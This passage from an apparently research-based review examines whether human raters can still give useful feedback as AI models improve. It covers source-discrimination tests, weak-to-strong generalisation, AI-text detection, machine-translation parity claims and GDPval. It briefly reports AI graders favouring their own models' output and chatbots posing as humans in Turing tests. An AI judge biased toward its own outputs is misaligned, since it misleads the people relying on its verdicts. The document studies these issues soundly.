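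Labels of this sort can be right more often than not, but the developer learns nothing new from them, because it already knows which model wrote each output and can create the same labels without raters. Geng and colleagues took pairs of answers from two small Qwen models and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. These labels agreed with those of an AI judge, GPT-4o, 80.5% of the time. Training on them raised another model's average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. A much more expensive dataset, with answers from stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) finds that labelling pairs by source also works for reasoning tasks.

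A model's size is still an unreliable guide to which answer in a particular pair is better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, though they label pairs by the same rule. Training on such labels can also make the student worse, as happened when Geng and colleagues labelled answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as better than those from models with 32 or 14 billion.

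Human raters can add the most signal on pairs where the weaker model wrote the better output. But a test that treats the stronger model's output as the right choice will mark raters wrong whenever they spot such a pair. If one pair in five is like this, a perfect judge of quality would score only 80%.

### Two answers from the same model

The biggest problem with inferring saturation from a failed source test is that feedback training often involves only one source. As Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the standard approach is to show people several answers from the same assistant and ask which they prefer, so they have no second source to detect. Some developers mix answers from many models, but the label still has to record which answer is better.

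A source test can badly underestimate raters in this situation. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of problems and another solves 62%, with each attempt succeeding or failing independently. Raters can always tell whether a solution is correct but have no other clue to its source. When asked which of two solutions to a problem came from the stronger model, they pick the correct one if only one is correct and guess otherwise. They will identify the stronger model's solution 51% of the time. At the standard significance level and 90% power, a team would need about 26,000 judgements to distinguish that score from chance.

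The same raters would supply excellent training labels. Two attempts at a problem by the 60% model differ in correctness 48% of the time, and the raters would pick the right answer in every such pair. Fewer pairs would differ in practice, because the model always solves some problems and never solves others. Raters can therefore give useful feedback without being able to identify the source.

Passing the test isn't sufficient either. Raters who recognise a model by its favourite phrases can't use them to tell two answers apart when that model wrote both.

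A failed test is more informative when the two models' success rates are far apart. In the calculation above, raters who see only correctness score 50% plus half the gap between those rates. If one model solves 90% of the problems and the other 30%, they score 80%. If raters are asked in a large test which solution is better and score close to 50% instead, either they can't see which solutions are correct or something else is distracting them, and they would probably have the same trouble with two answers from one model. A developer who knows the size of the gap can work out the expected score before running the test. If it is close to 50%, the developer will learn almost nothing about the raters from a failure.

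### Can a model learn more than its raters know?

A capable model has already learned a great deal from its original training, so labels may not be its only guide to what is better. It may need them mainly to show it which task people have in mind. If so, raters could remain useful even after they stop noticing many of the model's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tested this by using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers, then a large model that scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half the gap.

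The large models almost always did better than the small models used to train them, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. On 22 sets of language-classification tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. But they usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which was the task most similar to training on human feedback.

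The student can beat its teacher because it doesn't copy the teacher perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including the student's greater capacity, limits on how closely it can fit the labels, and stopping training before it learns the teacher's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives a rough rule that the student's improvement equals its disagreement with the teacher, so a student that reproduced every label would gain nothing.

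The kind of mistake in the labels therefore matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with equal accuracy but different errors. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved when they came from a simple teacher it could imitate exactly. In a more extreme version, the researchers added the teacher's opinion to every question so that the student could just repeat it, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

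Human errors may be easy for language models to imitate, since the models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic for this reason. But they also found that larger student models copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

Weak-to-strong generalisation can also fail when the teacher works on unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the simple method often left the student worse than its teachers when the data changed. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied misleading clues, such as the pasture behind most photographs of cows and the desert behind most of camels. If the share of atypical photographs differs between the data the teacher learned from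 and the data it labels, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows more generally that training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth.

More recent work has produced much better results on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion in judging chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of nine AI agents reached 97% within five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

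The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a system that scored them against the correct answers, and a developer with saturated raters would have no such system. No method can extract guidance from labels that are truly at chance. If a model improves after training on such labels, the improvement comes from capabilities it already had.

Between these extremes, a developer needs to know whether the raters' mistakes are random or shared, but can't tell from the labels alone. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a simple class of students with several imperfect teachers. Disagreements between the teachers reveal only the errors they don't all share. They construct two situations that can't be told apart without correct answers but call for opposite decisions about which teacher to trust more. A limited number of gold labels can resolve the question.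 In their analysis, the number needed to choose between teachers grows with the number of teachers but not with the complexity of the student.

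## Can people tell human work from AI work, and does that measure quality?

Published studies of whether people can tell human work from AI work make up the largest body of source-discrimination tests. People's scores in these studies range from chance to almost perfect, sometimes on the same texts. Few of the studies also tested whether raters could tell good work from bad, but many recorded the clues raters used, and most of those clues have little to do with whether a text is correct.

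### Early tests and the effect of training

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested people on text from GPT-2. Raters saw the first 16 tokens of a passage (roughly a dozen words) and guessed whether a person or a computer had written it. They guessed again each time the passage doubled in length, up to a maximum of 192 tokens. Crowd workers scored around 50% even at full length. University students who were first walked through ten examples scored over 70% on the same task.

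Ten examples seem a cheap way to rescue a failing test, but the students may also have been more careful or more motivated than the crowd workers. Clark and colleagues later tried training within a single pool of crowd workers, using GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes. They recruited 1,170 new raters and trained them in one of three ways:

- Some read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
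- Some practised on three texts, and after each guess saw the right answer with an explanation.
- Some practised on three pairs, each with one human text and one machine text.

The best of these methods, practice on single texts, raised accuracy only to about 55%. It was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain, and that gain was not significant within any of the three genres. Accuracy rose most for stories, by 8.6 percentage points, perhaps because the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively.

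Raters struggled partly because they disagreed about what machine writing looks like. Some took formal language, spelling mistakes or clear writing as signs of a person, while others took them as signs of a machine. Their confidence didn't reflect their accuracy either. Raters chose "definitely" for about half their answers whether the machine was GPT-2, which they could sometimes detect, or GPT-3, which they couldn't.

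People's ability to detect AI text did track one aspect of its quality in these early experiments. A language model picks each word from a list of candidates ranked by probability, and a setting controls how far down the list it may go. When Ippolito and colleagues limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates, people identified the source 64% of the time, compared with 77% under a looser limit. The strict setting prevented odd word choices and contradictions, which are what people notice. A trained software classifier did better on the strict setting (88%) than on the looser one (81%), because the strict setting made common words too common. People missed this because they don't count words as they read.

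GPT-2 made mistakes that any careful reader could see, so raters who recognized its text had often also picked out the worse text. Later models make fewer such mistakes, so raters have to rely on other cues to recognize machine-written text.

### Five people who were nearly always right

The best human results come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers took human-written articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American* and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Raters saw 60 articles at a time, half of them human, in random order. They labelled each one as human or AI, highlighted the clues they had used and explained their decision in a paragraph. They received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

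Four raters who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. A fifth rater, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did nearly as well. On the first batch of articles, these five frequent users labelled 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones as AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles, which included some by OpenAI's o1-pro that had been rewritten to avoid known signs of AI.

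A team that tested only the first four raters would have found no sign that they could tell the sources apart. It might have concluded that GPT-4o wrote as well as professional journalists, or that people could no longer tell the difference. Both conclusions would have been wrong, at least about people in general, because five other raters saw the difference on the same articles. The team would not have spotted the problem from the inexperienced raters' confidence, which averaged 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the frequent users.

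The sample was only five people, the articles were all short English nonfiction, and the models date from 2024. *Turing-like tests*, the large study described below, gives more modest support for the value of experience. Its 33 AI experts recognised AI answers more often than other raters did, but were no better at recognising human answers.

Majority votes also hid large differences between the five annotators. Annotator 3 caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the rewritten o1-pro articles. That model used contractions and slang, which this rater took as signs of a human author. The other four each caught at least 87% in both o1-pro batches. A developer relying only on Annotator 3 would have seen discrimination collapse when the new model arrived, even though only one rater's preferred clue had failed.

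### Why the clues rarely concern correctness

Russell and colleagues sorted the frequent users' explanations by the clues they mentioned. The most common were:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the raters noticed in AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only ... but also" |
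| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No small errors, few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every person quoted speaks in the same formal way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining and irrelevant detail |

Originality and clarity are part of good writing, and a quotation that sounds invented may well be invented. But the clues at the top of the table don't necessarily indicate a worse article. An article that uses "crucial" four times can be entirely accurate, and correct grammar is normally a merit. The researchers didn't study factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important clue for their raters, who read about a wide range of subjects.

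Some clues are accidental. One rater noticed that the models kept reusing names for the people in their articles, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included an Emily or a Sarah. A developer could remove that clue with one line of instructions. Raters who depended on it would then do worse on a source test, even though the articles' accuracy had not changed.

Inexperienced raters tended to misinterpret clues. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although the human articles contained more errors. Giving them a list of better clues might well improve their scores, but it would not teach them to notice a false claim.

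Clues about a text's source can also distort judgements of its quality. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Overall, they did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the model's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not it had.

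Length, typos, first-person pronouns and the language of costs and benefits influenced both the guesses and the agreement. A team that asks the same people "which is AI?" and "which is better?" therefore risks getting answers to both questions that reflect those people's opinion of AI. It is safer to put the two questions to separate groups, or at least to collect the quality judgements before mentioning AI.

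### Captions, conversations and eye movements

The broadest recent study of human detection is Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human raters. Each rater saw one answer, or one conversation, and said whether it came from a person or an AI. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, breaks down the scores:

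| Task | Human answers labelled "human" | AI answers labelled "AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

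The averages are all low, but some items, such as single words, contain little evidence of their source. Many of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026, including Blenderbot and ChatGPT-3.5 in the conversations. Training raters with feedback on their answers produced small gains, none of them significant in the language tasks.

A control in the eye-movement task shows how to recognise a test that is too hard for its raters. The researchers laid recorded eye movements over the wrong image. Raters spotted these mismatches only 50% of the time, although they caught 82% of sequences in which the eye stayed fixed on one random point. They could detect gross faults, but could not tell whether a plausible path belonged to the image. Their low scores on the real items are therefore weak evidence that the models' eye movements resemble people's.

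Researchers already had standard measures of caption quality, so the captions allow a direct comparison between passing for human and doing the job well. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP on those measures, but BLIP's captions passed for human more often, with raters recognising only 37% of them as AI. Other pairs of models were about equally easy to detect but differed in quality. Ranking these models by detectability would have put some of them in the wrong order.

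Software could identify a caption's source without assessing its quality. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of the captions without the images, so it could not check whether a caption described its picture correctly. It still recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of AI ones, well above the human raters. However, it had trained on far more examples than the raters had seen, and people did better when the researchers limited it to the few examples that people had received as feedback.

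### Images: 71% for early models, 54% for recent ones

Images show the clearest trend over time. Das's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, finds that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time and images from models released since 2025 54% of the time. By Lee's rule, given earlier, a team would need about 1,640 independent judgements to reliably distinguish 54% from chance, which means many smaller tests would show no difference.

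*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) analysed about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time overall. They did best on portraits and much worse on natural and urban landscapes.

The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of raters. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, but its author had chosen prestigious human works and thrown out AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands. He points out that the test therefore doesn't represent a world where many AI images have such faults. Someone rating ordinary outputs for a developer would see these faults and could give useful feedback about them. A source test meant to check those raters should therefore draw its outputs at random, and a low score on hand-picked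 items shouldn't count against them.

When people become less able to tell AI images from photographs, the images have improved in one way, because looking real is part of what the user wants. But an image of a harbour can look exactly like a photograph and still show three boats when the user asked for five. Raters can catch that error by counting the boats, even if they have no chance of identifying the image's source.

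### When people choose the machine

In the classic Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Bradley (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, reports on a study published in May 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The judges were right only 27% of the time, a d′ of about −0.87, which is an example of the below-chance scores discussed earlier.

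Judges noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human but misread it. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes one judge who was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it had "human vibes". Judges came much closer to an even split with another model, which they took for the human 56% of the time.

The cues the judges noticed had little to do with answer quality. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, explains that the models were instructed to adopt a specific human personality. Popular AI adds that they became more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. The judges apparently expected a machine to sound like a polished assistant, so they took the partner who didn't to be human. Training a model on these choices would teach it to sound casual.

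Judges can even identify a machine by how well it answers. Zhang and colleagues ran their own live test, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a mobile app and identified the two correctly every time. The researchers suggest several reasons, including differences in typing and the model's tendency to state that it was an AI when it refused a question. They also suggest that the model stood out because it could easily discuss technical points of chemistry and physics that most people find hard.

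The same researchers had found scores near 57% when judges only read finished conversations. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much the questioning contributed, but asking questions does let judges choose what evidence they get. In a follow-up with an open Llama model whose safeguards had been removed, accuracy was no longer perfect, though it rose as conversations grew longer. A developer whose raters fail on static outputs could let them ask the model follow-up questions before concluding that the raters have nothing to add.

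### AI models see what people miss

Untrained people struggle to identify AI text, but current AI models can do so with few errors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a short prompt, with no web access and no examples for comparison. On 36,427 documents from 24 existing datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people.

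Models' ability to tell human prose from AI prose is new. On a sample of 860 documents from Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 55% at judging whether a human or an AI wrote the text, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. Models don't succeed in every setting. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Those AI participants were posing as people, while Desai and colleagues used mostly essays, articles, reviews and stories, averaging about 750 words.

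The November results show that, at least for documents of this kind, a reader who knows what to look for can easily tell human texts from AI texts. A score of 50% by human raters therefore doesn't mean that the texts have become indistinguishable. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the raters' failure is a failure of readout.

Yet the same results make it very hard to treat source detection as a measure of judgement, because a model can recognise a reviewer's style without assessing whether the review is fair. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the *person* who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It relied on memory of people's writing, and accuracy depended on the model's familiarity with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writers of 92% of stories when it reported high familiarity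 with the author, and of fewer than 2% of texts when it reported none.

Removing the labels from two answers hides their source from most human raters, but it may not hide it from an AI judge. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a judge can identify which company's model wrote each answer, any preference it has for one company's models could affect its verdict.

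Even the gold label is debatable when people and models write together. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas from its prose, since a person may write up a model's ideas or have a model polish their own. Their benchmarks label any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set of documents in which the model had typically changed about 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. The two would therefore label a lightly edited document differently, and each label would be correct under its own definition. A source-discrimination test avoids this problem if the team generates the AI outputs itself and knows that its human writers worked without AI help.

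### Did machine translation reach human quality in 2018?

Machine translation offers the best historical test of the inference from "raters see no difference" to "the outputs are equally good". In 2018 one group of researchers made that inference, and others then re-evaluated the same translations with different raters and a different way of showing the text. Raters in these studies judged quality and were not asked to guess the source. The researchers then checked whether raters judged the human translations differently from the machine translations.

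Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft made the original claim in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of individual sentences from 0 to 100. The best Microsoft systems scored about the same as new translations by professionals, and higher than the reference translations that came with the test set. The paper defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations, so a less sensitive test is more likely to find parity.

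Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year with *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translation. Sometimes the translators saw single sentences and sometimes whole articles. They judged adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning of the Chinese) and fluency (whether it reads well in English) separately:

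| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When translators judged the adequacy of single sentences, the machine translation was slightly ahead of the human one, but the difference was not significant. When they judged whole articles, the human translation was significantly ahead. The systems and the kind of rater were the same in both rows.

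Some mistakes show up only when sentences are read together. If a system gives the same product one English name in the second sentence and another in the fifth, each sentence can look fine alone, and even a skilled rater couldn't detect the fault from one sentence. For such errors, more judgements in Microsoft's format would have added no oversight signal, and the remedy was to show the raters more text.

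The fluency rows also suggest that the choice of raters mattered, because the professionals preferred the human translation even when they saw single sentences. But unlike the crowd workers, the professionals compared two translations side by side and judged fluency by itself, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral and colleagues looked at expertise more directly by having professional translators and non-experts rank the same translations, with the surrounding sentences available. The professionals separated human from machine translations more clearly and agreed with one another more often.

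In the same paper, Toral and colleagues found a fault in the test material. About half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, which the systems were now translating back. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. When the researchers kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations ranked higher than the machine translations. They also found important problems in the human translations, so the machine had been compared with a weaker standard of human work.

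The apparent parity of 2018 came from at least three features of the evaluation (the raters, the unit of text and the choice of items) rather than from equal quality. Some later claims of parity may still be right. The systems of 2018 are long obsolete, and a modern system would have passed a much harder test if professionals rated it equal to other professional translators on whole, difficult documents.

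*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) measured on a larger scale how much the choice of raters matters. The study used leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from the 2020 evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which had already ranked them using crowd workers' scores. Freitag and colleagues gave the systems' outputs to professional translators who could see the full document. Instead of giving one overall score, the professionals marked each error as major or minor, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

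The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while the crowd workers' scores put some machines ahead of human translators. A developer who trusted the crowd would have thought its systems had caught up, and might have stopped looking for errors that professionals could still identify. The professionals also marked errors instead of giving overall scores, so some of the improvement may come from the method rather than the raters. Raters who have to say what is wrong with a sentence, and how serious it is, must look for faults that they can miss when forming an overall impression.

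Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic metrics, programs that score translations, matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowd workers did. By 2021, crowd workers' scores were losing their value for this task because they missed differences that experts could see, and because software could approximate the experts' judgments better at almost no cost.

WMT has since moved in the direction these criticisms suggested. Its 2025 findings are subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The organisers selected texts for their difficulty, supplied whole documents of several paragraphs and used professional annotators who marked errors. Difficulty matters because two translators of very different ability may translate an easy sentence perfectly. Raters would be right to call those translations equal, but a team would be wrong to conclude that the translators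 are equally good.

Professional evaluators may be approaching a limit too. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti and colleagues (2025) scored human evaluators and automatic metrics in the same way, by how well each matched a reference set of human judgements. The best automatic metrics often ranked level with the human evaluators or above them. Proietti and colleagues urge caution about calling this parity, and the history of the 2018 claim is one good reason to be cautious. Because metrics are scored on agreement with human annotations, a metric's score doesn't improve when it correctly catches an error that the reference annotators missed, and it can fall. If human evaluators and metrics now agree with the reference about equally well, finding out which of them judges translations better requires a gold label more reliable than those annotations.

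## Can raters tell weak models from strong ones?

When both outputs come from AI models, experimenters usually hide the models' names, ask raters which answer is better and check whether one model wins more often. They rarely ask which model wrote which answer. If the stronger model wins 80% of the time, raters can evidently see some difference. An even split is harder to interpret, because the answers may be equally good, raters may miss the difference, or raters may have strong preferences that cancel out.

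### Close contests in large preference datasets

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, leaving out ties. In half of these pairs, the favoured model won at least 82% of the votes, 32 points more than an even split. By his sample-size rule, about 26 votes are enough to detect a preference that strong.

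In six of the 34 pairs (17.6%), the favoured model won at most 60% of the votes, a margin of 10 points or less over an even split. The typical margin in this group was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect reliably. Lee puts typical Arena budgets at 500 votes or fewer. With 200 votes, a preference this small would reach statistical significance only about half the time. He concludes that an inconclusive result often means only that the team collected too few judgements.

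Some contests were also close outside chat, with a margin of 10 points or less in 14.2% of image comparisons and 41% of code comparisons. The code figure is surprising because that platform ran the programs and showed raters the results.

These percentages don't measure how often raters are saturated. With only 34 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 17.6% runs from roughly 8% to 34%. The sample also overrepresents easy contests, since pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. Because the votes have no gold labels, it is unclear whether 41% of the code comparisons were close because the models had similar skills or because raters missed bugs in programs that ran.

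More votes would not have made the small preferences any larger, although they can establish that a 53% preference is real. Lee found that the margins after 50 votes were strongly correlated with the later ones (0.93), and pairs that started close usually stayed close.

### Strong preferences that cancel out

Suppose one model wins 80% of comparisons on coding requests and 20% on requests for poems. If users ask for each equally often, the overall split is 50–50. Raters have a clear preference on each kind of request, but the overall split is the same as if they couldn't tell the models apart. A developer who took the even split as a sign of saturation would stop collecting labels that are still useful, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons.

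Lee uses this kind of variation to explain why curated prompts should widen margins. MT-Bench, a benchmark he compares with Chatbot Arena, has a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit scoring guidelines. If its designers pick tasks on which one model is consistently better, fewer preferences cancel out. For pairs of models that appeared on both platforms, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench.

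It is less clear whether the margins were wider on MT-Bench. Lee writes that they were, and that samples of 50 or 100 judgements detected differences more often there, but his tables give MT-Bench a smaller median margin (28.5 points against 32.1). Three of its 15 pairs were within 10 points, and detecting the difference in a typical one of these would take almost 1,900 judgements. Curated prompts seem to make preferences more consistent, but they can't create a difference between two models that perform almost equally well on the chosen tasks.

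### Eight models with almost the same score

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings instead of votes. Each of 47 volunteers put 62 questions to ten AI systems and rated how faithful each answer was to a reference answer written by experts, from 1 ("completely unfaithful") to 5 ("completely faithful"). This took about 60 hours per person and produced 29,140 ratings.

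The ten systems fell into two groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.1 and 3.0, while the other eight, including ChatGPT and Llama 4 Maverick, averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. When the ratings were converted to a scale from 0% (completely faithful to the reference) to 100% (not faithful at all), the better group scored 47–49% and the other group 78–81%.

Aledhari and colleagues then ran equivalence tests on the eight low-rated systems and concluded that every pair was within 5 percentage points. Their published confidence intervals make this look too strong for the pairs that were furthest apart. Llama scored 77.6% and ChatGPT 80.4%, but their intervals imply that the gap could be as large as 6.6 points if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, as they are in the test the paper describes. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because the systems'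 scores tended to rise and fall together, and would probably support the 5-point limit.

The eight systems may not be equivalent even if their scores are. All eight scored near the bottom of the scale, with plenty of room to do better, as Claude and Gemini showed, but a much worse system could have scored less than one point lower. The scale also measures how closely an answer follows one particular reference, so a wrong answer and a correct answer with a different structure can both score 2. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that Chatbot Arena shows no such separation between the two groups.

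ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were both running GPT-5.2, so they should have scored about the same, and they did, at 80.4% and 79.9%. But the six other low-rated systems also scored within 3 points of both. Since unrelated models scored almost the same as two copies of one model, these scores can't show that the unrelated models are equally good.

The two leaders also had similar averages, but for a different reason. Gemini did much better than Claude on reasoning (26.3% against 40.1%, where lower is better) and much worse on professional knowledge (82.7% against 45.9%). Because these differences were in opposite directions, they don't show in the overall averages. On mathematics, coding and safety, the two models scored within 2 points of each other.

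The blinding was also imperfect, because the volunteers had collected the answers themselves before rating unlabelled copies and may have remembered where some came from. If so, their opinions of the companies could have contributed to the gap between the groups.

### GDPval: an hour of expert attention per comparison

A rater who skims two answers in a minute may miss differences that a careful specialist would find. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave specialists more time in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which call for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Each takes a professional about seven hours on average.

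The researchers compared AI models with human professionals on 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

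Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Random choices would score 50% on this measure without ties, and about 56% if a third were ties. Experts often disagreed about which work was better, even with an hour per comparison.

The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers link to AI models' tendency to favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, for instance when grading required internet access.

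The cost of expert judgement limits how small a preference such a test can detect. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert seeing a task for the first time needs 109 minutes to assess a model's work, which costs about $86 at median wages. By Lee's rule, detecting a 56% preference takes about 731 judgements, which would cost roughly $63,000. Detecting a 52% preference would cost more than half a million dollars.

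### Did the experts know which work was AI-made?

Patwardhan and colleagues say in a footnote that experts may have been able to identify the models from their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but left style and content alone, so that experts would judge the work as the model produced it.

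As in the study of moral justifications, some experts may have marked work down because they believed an AI had made it. Nobody asked the experts to guess the source, so the size of this effect is unknown. A source-discrimination test could also check whether the blinding worked. If experts ranked the work first and guessed its source afterwards, the researchers could see whether those who guessed correctly had ranked the models differently.

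The experts also responded to features that had little to do with substance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared when a prompt told it to check its files thoroughly, and this prompt, together with some technical changes, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text work and 45–48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Claude's particular strength in visual presentation may explain part of this gap, but the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations.

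A win rate also counts every loss the same. Other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

### What happens when models almost always win?

In the original study, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores have since risen a long way. The latest published results on the original measure appear to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which include:

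| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

"Wins or ties" is an awkward measure of quality because a tie can mean that the expert saw no difference. If experts stopped reading carefully and called every comparison a tie, every model would score 100%. A rising score could therefore come from better models or from raters noticing fewer differences. The public leaderboard also lists wins alone, which Epoch AI uses by default. A team worried about saturation should check both figures, and especially whether the share of ties is growing.

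If models come to beat professionals almost every time, GDPval will be a poor way to compare them with each other. Suppose one model beats professionals in 95% of comparisons and another in 97%. A team would need about 2,000 comparisons per model to detect that difference reliably. If experts instead compared the two models directly, the second would win about 63% of the time under the formula that links choices to scores, and the team would need only about 156 comparisons to detect that.

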